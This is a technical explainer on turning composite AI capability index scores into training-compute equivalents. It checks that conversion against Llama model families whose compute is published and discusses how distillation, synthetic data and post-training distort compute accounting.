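# Testing index-derived compute equivalents against training runs with known compute

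## How an index score is converted into a compute equivalent

A compute equivalent expresses an AI model's capability as an amount of training computation. If one language model does better than another across a broad set of tests, its compute equivalent is the computation the weaker model's developer would have needed to match it by enlarging the training run and changing nothing else. Researchers use compute equivalents to estimate how fast training methods improve and to compare models whose developers publish little about how they built them. They infer a compute equivalent in two steps, first combining many test results into a single score and then converting differences in that score into multiples of computation. Both steps rest on assumptions, and researchers have seldom checked the second against training runs whose size and method are public.

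### Training compute and recipes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Two quantities largely determine it: the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens, the words and word fragments of the training text. Each token costs about six operations per parameter, two for the model's prediction and four for working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. That gives a rule of thumb, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, also adopt:

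training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the result. The figure usually covers only the main training run. It excludes earlier experiments, the computation that produced any synthetic training text, and often the post-training stage, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. For the largest models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

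A training run's recipe is everything about it except its size, including the network architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), settings such as the learning rate, the choice of data, and post-training. A better recipe reaches the same performance with less compute, and the factor by which it reduces the compute needed is its compute multiplier. If an old recipe needs 4 × 10²³ FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 1 × 10²³, the multiplier is 4. Such savings are usually called "algorithmic progress". In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models, prefers "software progress" because much of the saving may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

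### From many benchmarks to one score

Capability is harder to measure than compute because any one benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, separates models only over a narrow range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A composite capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one score per model.

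The method in that paper now underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. One equation relates every model to every benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, which is the number the index reports, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The benchmark's steepness, α, is how quickly scores on it rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the bracket is zero, so the expected score is 50%.

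The number of index points that a ten-percentage-point gain represents depends on where the model started on the benchmark's curve and how steeply that curve rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's current scale. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

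A computer fits all the values of C, D and α together to reproduce the observed scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. If it shares an easy benchmark with an older model and a hard benchmark with a newer one, the overlap puts all three on the same scale. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and the current fitting method also gives a range of plausible values for each score.

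Epoch AI fits the scores to benchmark results alone, without using training compute or release dates and without assuming how capability relates to compute, date or developer. This makes a meaningful test against known compute possible, because if compute figures had helped to set the scores, some agreement between the two would have been built in. But it also means that the scale has no unit of compute, so converting a score into a compute equivalent takes a separate, second step.

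The first step reduces a model's abilities to one number. This works tolerably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted equation accounts for about 81% of the variation between models on average. But Ho and colleagues also found that several of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. This weakness carries over into the second step, which gives two models with the same C the same compute equivalent, however different their strengths.

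### From a score to an amount of compute

The second step assumes that, for any one recipe, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k ln F + b

The index score is modeled as k ln F + b, where F is training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope, k, is how much the score rises each time compute grows by a factor of about 2.72. The offset, b, is the part of the score that compute does not explain, which researchers interpret as the quality of the training recipe. Ho and colleagues use k = 0.168, an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 to the score and a tenfold increase adds about 0.39, whatever the starting amount.

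Suppose a developer trains two models with the same recipe and different amounts of compute. Then

C₁ = k ln F₁ + b  
C₂ = k ln F₂ + b

Subtracting the first line from the second removes b and leaves C₂ − C₁ = k ln(F₂/F₁). Write ΔC for the difference in score, divide by k and undo the logarithm:

F₂/F₁ = exp(ΔC/k)

The conversion gives a ratio, not an amount of FLOP. Getting an amount requires picking a reference recipe with a known offset and calculating how much compute that recipe would need to reach the score.

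The same line also yields a multiplier for better recipes. Let an old and a new recipe reach the same score, so that k ln F(old) + b(old) = k ln F(new) + b(new). Rearranging gives

F(old)/F(new) = exp(Δb/k)

where Δb is the improvement in the offset. Among the frontier models in their data, meaning the most capable at the time of release, Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly multiplier is then exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

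Both formulas have k in the denominator of an exponent, which is an uncomfortable place for an uncertain number.

### A worked example: GPT-4 to GPT-5

Ho and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of 1.60 and GPT-5-high (GPT-5 from August 2025, set to high reasoning effort) a score of 2.65, a gap of 1.05. Their paper contains the scores and slopes but not the multiples below, which are calculated from them. The slopes of 0.20 and 0.12 are the highest and lowest they found for individual Llama families. For comparison, the table also includes a small gap of 0.1 and a gap of 0.55, the frontier score's rise in a typical year.

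| Slope k | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.55 (one year at the frontier) | Gap of 1.05 (GPT-4 to GPT-5-high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.6× | 16× | 190× |
| 0.168 | 1.8× | 26× | 520× |
| 0.12 | 2.3× | 98× | 6,300× |

At the average slope, GPT-5-high corresponds to about 520 times the compute of GPT-4. The other two slopes from the same paper give about 190 times and about 6,300 times, a 33-fold spread. For the gap of 0.1, the spread is only 1.4-fold. Compute equivalents are much less sensitive to the slope for models with similar scores than for models years apart, but people usually want the distant comparisons.

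The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI says that the scale is arbitrary and that a model's score can shift when new results come in, even if the model's own data have not changed. The fit currently places Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026 put GPT-4 at 126.19, which is 23.81 points below GPT-5. The units matter here because the public index uses a different scale from the paper. Dividing the 23.81-point gap by 0.168 would imply a compute multiple with more than sixty digits.

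The paper's slope must be rescaled to match the public index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the public index, so a slope of 0.168 becomes roughly 4.0 points. With this slope, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is equivalent to about 385 times the compute, down from 520. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 120.78 to 130.06, which corresponds to a range from about 1,500 times the compute at the low end to about 150 times at the high end. These figures are rough because Epoch AI has changed both the data and the fitting method since the paper. They suggest that a GPT-4-to-GPT-5 multiple would be accurate only to within a factor of about three, even if the uncertain slope were known exactly.

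### What the multiple contains

None of these numbers is an estimate of how much compute OpenAI used. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have different recipes, so the offset does not cancel as it did in the derivation. Keeping it in gives

exp(ΔC/k) = (F₂/F₁) × exp(Δb/k)

The multiple is the growth in actual compute times the compute multiplier of the better recipe. Epoch AI and others call this kind of product "effective compute". If OpenAI had used ten times as much compute on GPT-5 as on GPT-4, a multiple of 520 would leave a factor of 52 for the recipe. If it had used the same amount on both, the recipe would account for all 520. OpenAI did not publish the training compute of either model at release, so we cannot work out the split from the index alone. Using the average rate of recipe improvement, sixfold a year, would assume the rate that needs testing. Over the 2.4 years between the two releases, that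 rate comes to about 74-fold, which would leave about sevenfold for compute.

Read strictly, the figure of 520 means that OpenAI could have reached GPT-5's score in 2023 by running GPT-4's recipe at 520 times the scale. There are three reasons to doubt this. First, GPT-5 can work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes computation each time someone uses the model. F doesn't include that computation, so the formula treats the whole benefit as an improvement in the recipe. Second, the straight line might bend at scales far beyond the data. Third, a new recipe might change the slope as well as the offset. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility and say they lacked the data to examine it in detail.

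Epoch AI found that the frontier of the public index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At a slope of 4.0 points per unit of the natural log of compute, a rise of 14 points a year is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 33 each year, and a rise of 6 points to multiplying it by about 4.5. These multipliers include the effects of extra compute, better training recipes and longer reasoning.

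Known growth in compute provides only a weak check on the slope k. The frontier score rose by 0.55 a year. Subtracting 0.297 for better recipes leaves 0.253, which at a slope of 0.168 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. This is close to the fivefold growth in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but other slopes give broadly similar results. The lowest slope, 0.12, with its yearly rise in b of 0.40, gives 3.5-fold growth, and the highest, 0.20, with a rise of 0.26, gives 4.3-fold. The results are similar because the offset b is defined as whatever remains of the score after subtracting k ln F, so the two parts add up to roughly the right total at any slope. Testing the slope requires cases in which the compute and the change in recipe are known independently of the index.

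### The rates under test

Two published rates depend on composite indices. According to the first, which comes from the ECI, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

The second comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, produced by a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of results in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted at 25%. The index has no fitted difficulties, so a point gained on an easy test counts as much as a point gained on a hard one if the two tests have the same weight.

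The mix of tests also changes. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) added two benchmarks and removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which models had stopped improving measurably. An earlier revision had a larger effect, even though no model had become worse. Top models scored 73 on the old version and 50 or below on version 4.0, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Any compute equivalent based on this index therefore has to use scores from a single version.

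Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a version that averaged ten benchmarks and estimated a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year by tracking the least compute with which any model had reached a given score. This method needs no slope because it compares models at the same score. It also measures something slightly different from the ECI figure of sixfold a year. Scher's figure is a catch-up rate, the speed at which later and often smaller models reach a level that another model has already attained, while the ECI figure tracks the recipes of frontier models. Some gap is expected because followers can learn from the leaders or even train on their outputs, but this gap is wide. Over two years, sixfold a year compounds to 36-fold, while Scher's range compounds to between 256-fold and 3,600-fold.

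Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which gives an older figure of about threefold a year. They measured performance by language-modelling loss, or how badly a model predicts the next token, on two standard collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They did not use a composite index, and they set out to measure only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. A gain from instruction-following or reasoning training would raise a model's index score but might not lower its loss. The threefold figure and the sixfold, or even sixtyfold, figure could therefore both be correct because they measure different things, and comparisons between them are indirect.

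## What makes a training run a fair test of the conversion

Testing the conversion means predicting the ratio of two models' training compute from their index scores and comparing the prediction with the actual ratio. Few pairs of models allow a fair test, because both models' compute and training recipes must be known, and the conversion must have been derived without using that pair.

A training run is a fair test only if its compute is known. If the compute figure is itself a guess, a mismatch with the index-derived estimate could come from an error in the guess rather than in the index.

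The offset b cancels only when two models share a training recipe. When the recipes differ, someone has to measure the compute multiplier between them separately, for instance by training small models with each recipe. Without that measurement, some choice of multiplier would make any gap in score fit the formula.

Independence from the data used to fit the conversion is the easiest condition to break by accident. Ho and colleagues estimated their slope of 0.168 from twelve Llama models, four in each of three generations. Checking the slope against those models would only show how well the line fits its own data. A fair test would be to fit the slope to two generations and predict the third, or to check the original slope against another developer's models.

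A fair test also needs a compute figure that doesn't depend on benchmark scores. When a developer discloses very little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the procedure. Researchers collect models with known compute, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and read off the compute that matches the new model's scores. This is a sensible way to fill a gap in a database, but a test that used such a figure would be comparing two numbers derived from benchmark scores. Epoch AI labels these figures so that users can exclude them from studies of benchmarks and compute, as it tells them to do.

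### Fold error

Fold error is the predicted compute ratio divided by the known one. A value of 1 is a perfect match, 2 means the prediction was twice the known ratio, and 0.5 means it was half.

Suppose a developer uses the same recipe to train two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, each on 2 trillion tokens. The runs take 8.4 × 10²² and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so the known ratio is 10. If the larger model scores 0.30 higher on the scale of Ho and colleagues, the predicted ratio at their average slope is exp(0.30/0.168), or about 6.0. The fold error is then 6.0/10, or 0.6.

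For the same gap, the lowest slope, 0.12, predicts a ratio of 12.2 (a fold error of 1.2), while the highest, 0.20, predicts 4.5 (a fold error of 0.45). Anyone running a test therefore has to choose the slope before looking at the actual ratio.

If the recipes differ, the ratio of the two models' compute equivalents should reflect the difference in recipe as well as in compute. A new model that used five times the compute of the old one, with a recipe whose measured multiplier is 4, should have a compute equivalent 20 times as large. The fold error is then the ratio predicted from the index divided by 20.

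The typical size of a miss, ignoring its direction, is more informative than an average of the fold errors. Fold errors of 0.5 and 2 are both misses by a factor of 2, but their ordinary average is 1.25 and their geometric mean is 1, the same as for two exact estimates.

### How well anyone knows the compute

A training run makes the best test when its developer publishes the numbers of parameters and training tokens, because the rule of thumb then gives the compute with little room for error. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, only the active parameters count.

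The next best test is a run whose developer published how long the chips ran. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, one version of its image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of a single V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. Epoch AI multiplies that time by the chip's peak speed and by an assumed utilisation of 30%, the share of peak speed that the run achieved, and gets 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30% to 50%, and at 50% the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, about 1.7 times as high. Missing details can create more uncertainty than this. MedBERT's developers didn't report the number format they used to train the medical language model, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty.

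The weakest compute figures, such as Epoch AI's for GPT-4, come from outsiders who piece together the hardware and training time from secondhand reports.

Epoch AI grades each compute estimate by how far off it might be, at 90% confidence. A test needs the ratio of two estimates, which is less certain than either. The last column of the table shows the uncertainty in that ratio, calculated from Epoch AI's ranges assuming that the two errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale.

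| Grade | Typical basis | One model: within a factor of | Ratio of two models: within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Published parameters and tokens, or nearly complete hardware details | 3 | 4.7 |
| Likely | Hardware time published, but an important detail missing | 10 | 26 |
| Speculative | Outsiders' ranges for hardware and training time | 31 | 130 |

Errors in two "Confident" figures could easily mask a fold error of 0.6, since each figure would need to be off by only about 1.3-fold, in opposite directions. Figures based on published parameters and tokens should be much more accurate than the "Confident" grade requires, so they are the ones to use for a test. With two "Speculative" figures, almost any prediction would pass.

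The choice of models can also bias the result. To find large training runs, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* searched for benchmark scores at least as high as those of the weakest models known to have used more than 1e25 FLOP. This search is less likely to find large runs that produced poor models, so the recipes in the database probably look a little better than recipes in general.

### How errors get in

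GPT-2 is old and much studied, but its training compute is still uncertain because OpenAI disclosed the size of the model and of its training text but not the number of epochs, or passes through that text. Epoch AI assumes 20 epochs in its database and gives 12 as the most likely single value. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, calculates about 42 and calls the numbers shaky. For the version with 1.5 billion parameters, at about 10.7 billion tokens per epoch, training compute would be 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP at 12 epochs, 1.9 × 10²¹ at 20 and 4.0 × 10²¹ at 42. Researchers have since matched GPT-2 with newer methods, and any multiplier they calculate has the same 3.5-fold spread.

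Simple errors in a database can distort results more. Scher's first estimates of the catch-up rate used Epoch AI's compute figures unchanged and were as high as 200-fold a year. Scher traced the excess to wrong entries for a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, and corrected them. The published range is 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

Scher's method follows only the model with the least training compute at each score, so random errors in the compute estimates don't cancel, and a couple of bad estimates could distort the trend. If an estimate is ten times too low, that model becomes the lowest at its score and sets the trend. An estimate that is ten times too high usually drops out, unless that model was the first to reach the score.

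Qwen3-Omni's training compute is also easy to record wrongly. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the model handles text, images, audio and video with six modules. The main module has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on each token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute tenfold. The vision module comes from an earlier model, and the audio module was trained separately on 20 million hours of recordings. Counting only the newest stage of training would therefore understate the total, and understating compute distorts a catch-up rate more than overstating it does.

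The problem is worse over short intervals. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total would be an implausible 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

Scher's results also depend on the quality of the compute figures. The median rate is 13-fold a year with only the "Confident" estimates, 16-fold with the "Likely" ones added, and 70-fold with all the rest included.

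### What counts as training compute

So far, "known compute" has meant an accurate count of the operations in a training run. Some models also depend on computation outside that run, so even a perfect count can be misleading for them.

Distillation is the clearest case. Researchers at Hugging Face trained DistilBERT to imitate BERT, a Google language model. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports that DistilBERT had 40% fewer parameters than BERT and kept 97% of its score on GLUE, a set of nine language tests (77.0 against 79.5). Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that DistilBERT needed only 3% of BERT's training compute.

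That last figure may apply to a different model. Sanh and colleagues compare DistilBERT's training with that of RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and give no compute for BERT. DistilBERT took 8 chips about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. RoBERTa took 1,024 chips a day, or 24,576 chip-hours, so DistilBERT used about 2.9% as many chip-hours as RoBERTa. The saving over BERT could be quite different.

Much of the student model's performance came from its teacher, BERT. The student started with weights copied from half of BERT's layers, and starting from random values instead lowered its GLUE score by 3.69 points. Removing the ordinary training objective, predicting hidden words in the text, lowered the score by only 0.31 points.

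A full account of a distilled model's compute would include training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce answers for the student to copy. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so running BERT (110 million parameters) as the teacher would add roughly 55% to the compute used to train DistilBERT (66 million). When the teacher is more than three times the student's size, running it takes more compute than training the student.

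Leaving out the teacher makes the student's recipe look too efficient. Taken at face value, the 3% figure gives the student a multiplier of about 33. Counting the teacher's training compute as well brings the multiplier below 1. Distillation within a model family also biases the fitted slope. Meta, for example, distilled the small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth. Distillation like this raises the smaller models' scores, so compute seems to matter less and the fitted slope is too low, which makes every compute equivalent too large.

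Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, has a similar effect. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write much of the text for phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme example. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Leaving out that compute is a small error by the standards of the table above. Leaving out the compute used to train GPT-4o is a larger error, and it too makes the newer recipe look more efficient than it is.

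Post-training compute used to be small enough to ignore. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reasoning training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, while the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. Leaving out that compute would inflate a multiplier by a factor of only 1.2. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and expected that it could soon make up most of the total at the frontier. Counting only pre-training would then understate the total by a factor of two or more, again favouring the newer model.

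GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, equivalent to about 28 times the compute at the average slope. Yet Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably used less, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If so, the training recipe would have to account for more than the whole 28-fold gain. Both compute figures are outsiders' estimates, so comparing the two models can't test whether it did.

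Reasoning models raise a further difficulty because the formula counts gains from computation at answering time as gains from the training recipe. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 50 points with extended reasoning and 41 without. Both scores come from the same trained model, so the ratio of training compute is 1, and a formula that contains only training compute can't produce both.

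Scher leaves out the computation a model uses when answering, arguing that it costs little in absolute terms and that catastrophic risk depends on whether a model can do a task at all. That is reasonable for assessing risk, but a test of the conversion still needs models that use the same reasoning effort or no reasoning.

Accounting rules differ on what to include in a model's training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting data curation and the teacher models used for distillation, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do, but excluding openly available resources. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training but excludes synthetic data generation. Scher found that the database entries usually cover only pre-training. A single model could therefore have several defensible totals, so a fair test has to apply the same rule to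 both models.

### Whether to keep distilled models

Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main analysis because they want to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, especially at the frontier, and distillation from a teacher model obscures that relationship. Many distilled models are also cheaper, weaker versions of a frontier model. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell which models to exclude. Developers often don't disclose distillation, and even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model on release, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

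Scher calls it unprincipled to exclude models trained with help from existing ones when measuring catch-up. Developers will use such help by default, so latecomers do have lower costs. Scher allows for exceptions where a developer restricts access to its models, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

The two sides are answering different questions. Suppose a frontier model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and an equally capable distilled copy took 3 × 10²³. The smaller figure is the right one for estimating how soon others will have enough compute to reach that capability, because the teacher already exists, but the wrong one for estimating how far better methods can push the frontier. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level with less compute but doesn't let it go correspondingly further by using 10²⁵ FLOP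 again. The conversion from score to compute assumes that it could. Distilled models therefore belong in a test of Scher's rate but not in a test of the slope.

Excluding distilled models made little difference to Ho and colleagues' result. Including them added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family and lowered the average slope from 0.168 to 0.1625 and the yearly gain from about sixfold to about fivefold. This is only mildly reassuring, since both versions of the data could contain models with undisclosed distillation.

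### Why agreement is not a test

Ho and colleagues also estimated the yearly gain in two other ways and got about 10-fold and 20-fold. They treat the rough agreement with their sixfold figure as a sanity check. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed a wider set of studies and doubts that so many approaches would indicate rapid progress by coincidence.

The agreement between the estimates probably isn't a coincidence, but shared data could explain some of it. All three of Ho and colleagues' methods use the same capability scores and compute figures. If the records for newer models leave out a teacher model's compute, the missing compute will show up as better software in all three. Scher's estimate is somewhat more independent because it uses a different index, but its compute figures also come from Epoch AI's database.

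Agreement between statistical methods helps rule out a quirk in one of them, but it can't reveal a mistake in the data they all share. The estimates are also too imprecise for agreement to mean much, because the 10-fold figure is the median of results that range from 2-fold to 400-fold. An independent test needs a compute ratio that comes from the training runs themselves. The simplest source is a developer who trained several sizes of one model and published the parameter and token counts for each.

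## Known compute ratios within one model family

Meta has released its Llama language models in families of several sizes and published their parameter and training token counts. Models within a family are trained with much the same recipe, so the offset b should cancel, and the score gap between the smallest and largest models should imply the same compute ratio as the published counts.

The original LLaMA models range from 6.7 billion parameters trained on 1.0 trillion tokens to 65.2 billion trained on 1.4 trillion, as Touvron, Lavril and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* (2023). By the rule of thumb, those runs took 4.0 × 10²² and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a ratio of 13.6. For Llama 2 the ratio is 10, because the models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters were both trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to the model list in Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability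 of Language Model Performance* (2024). For Llama 3.1, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the model with 405 billion parameters and a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, the model with 8 billion parameters took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which makes the ratio about 53.

### The slope of each family

Ho and colleagues fitted a line of score against log compute to each family and calculated the yearly compute saving that each slope implies. They did this for the models with the highest scores at each date (the capability frontier) and for the models with the highest offsets (the recipe frontier). The Qwen 2.5 row comes from a second run of the analysis that kept distilled models.

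| Family | Slope k | Yearly saving, capability frontier (95% interval) | Yearly saving, recipe frontier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 8× (4–20) | 10× (9–20) |

The familiar figure of sixfold a year is an average across model families whose individual slopes imply rates from fourfold to twentyfold. The intervals are also too narrow, because they include only the uncertainty from the offset's uneven rise over time, not the uncertainty in each family's slope.

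A test within one model family is far from exact. Ho and colleagues count four models in each Llama family, but Meta released Llama 3.1 in only three sizes, so the fourth is presumably a variant. Ruan and colleagues tried extrapolating benchmark scores from the compute of a single family and found that it typically took at least five models. Even then the results were erratic, with Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and OPT, an older Meta family, each giving an accurate extrapolation on one task and a poor one on another.

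### Predicting each family from the other two

A held-out test is still possible with these numbers. Ho and colleagues didn't run one, so the results below are calculated from their rounded slopes and Meta's compute figures. Leave out one Llama family, average the slopes of the other two, and use that average to predict the ratio between the omitted family's smallest and largest models. If the omitted family has slope k, its fitted line puts those two models k × ln(known ratio) apart. Converting that gap with the average slope of the others, k′, gives

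predicted ratio = (known ratio)^(k/k′)

| Family left out | Known ratio | Score gap on its fitted line | Slope from the other two | Predicted ratio | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 13.6 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 19 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 12 | 0.23 |

The estimates are off by factors of 1.4, 2.2 and 4.3, with a geometric mean of about 2.3. Errors of this size might seem tolerable in a method used to compare models whose effective compute differs by a factor of hundreds.

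The score gaps are more worrying. All three families span almost the same distance on the index, about 0.47, although their compute ratios range from tenfold to 53-fold. Any single slope therefore gives nearly the same estimated compute ratio for all three. The overall average slope of 0.168 gives estimates between 15-fold and 17-fold. No one could tell from the scores alone that Llama 3.1 covers a range of compute five times as wide as Llama 2 does.

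Part of the large miss on Llama 3.1 comes from that width. Over a tenfold step in compute, the same slopes would predict 4.3-fold for Llama 3.1, which is too low by a factor of 2.3 and about as bad as the miss for Llama 2. The Qwen 2.5 models provide a small check from another developer. With the Llama average slope of 0.168, a tenfold step in compute among them would look like about eightfold. This is good agreement, although distillation may have flattened the Qwen slope.

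This is an easier test of the index than comparing two actual models would be, because both ends of each range come from a fitted line, which smooths out the scatter of individual models. Each prediction also depends on only two slopes, both from the same company.

### The odd slope of Llama 3.1

Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 came out so low. As far as they knew, Meta hadn't distilled the smaller models. They were more suspicious of this family's estimates but kept them because they had no strong reason to drop them.

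*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. This may have flattened the slope as distillation would, whether or not it counts as distillation. Ho and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

Targeted data may have had a similar effect. In one experiment, Meta added the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), to the final phase of pre-training. Results on the matching validation sets improved by 24.0% and 6.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and hardly at all for the 405-billion one. Meta kept benchmark training sets out of the data for the released models, so the effect seen in this experiment can't directly explain their scores. But their final phase gave extra weight to high-quality mathematics and code, and small models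 may have gained more from that data.

One known difference between the model sizes should make the slope steeper. The 8-billion model was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter and the 405-billion model on about 39. Meta judged 405 billion parameters to be close to optimal for its compute budget, but trained the small models for much longer than was optimal so that they would perform better for their running cost. This extra training adds less capability per FLOP, so the 8-billion model should score lower than the best model trainable with the same compute, which would widen the gap between the two models' scores. This makes the slope of 0.12 harder to explain. It also means that a family whose sizes differ this much in tokens per parameter only approximately shares "one recipe".

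Meta's benchmark results suggest that capability may not rise in a straight line with log compute. From 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, compute rose about ninefold, and scores rose from 48.3% to 66.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 32.8% to 46.7% on the science questions of GPQA. From 70 billion to 405 billion, compute rose another sixfold, but the scores reached only 73.3% and 51.1%. Converting the scores to log-odds undoes the index's S-shaped curve, and dividing the gains by the rise in log compute makes the two steps comparable. By this measure, the gain in the upper step was about half that in the lower step on MMLU-Pro and about a third on GPQA.

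A benchmark ceiling can't explain this pattern on GPQA, because the largest model still got nearly half the questions wrong. Using the 405-billion-parameter model to help train the 70-billion-parameter model would produce the pattern, because it would bring the smaller model's score closer to the larger one's. Diminishing returns to compute would also produce it, and three model sizes aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

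### Slopes fitted to all models at once

Each family has few models, so one option is to use every model whose compute is known. Ho and colleagues did this in two ways and got very different answers.

A line fitted to score against log compute for all the models together had a slope of 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24). The implied saving is 2.7-fold a year at the capability frontier and 3.5-fold at the recipe frontier. This slope is biased upwards because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, and a fit on compute alone attributes the gains from both to compute. It therefore understates how much of the improvement came from better recipes.

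The other approach was a regression with release date as well as compute:

C = k ln F + b(Y − Y₀)

Here Y is the model's release date, Y₀ is the earliest release date in the data, and b is now the yearly gain at fixed compute. The estimated gain is 0.37, and the estimated compute saving is 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. Together these imply a slope of about 0.12. Compute and release date have risen together for years, so the data provide little information for separating their effects, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

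Adding one variable moved the slope from 0.22 to about 0.12, far outside the interval around the pooled estimate. The Llama models were probably in both fits. A slope of 0.22 predicts a compute ratio of 8 or 9 for each Llama family, which is close for Llama 2 but a sixfold underestimate for Llama 3.1. The regression's slope of about 0.12 predicts 40 to 50, which is close for Llama 3.1 but at least a fourfold overestimate for Llama 2.

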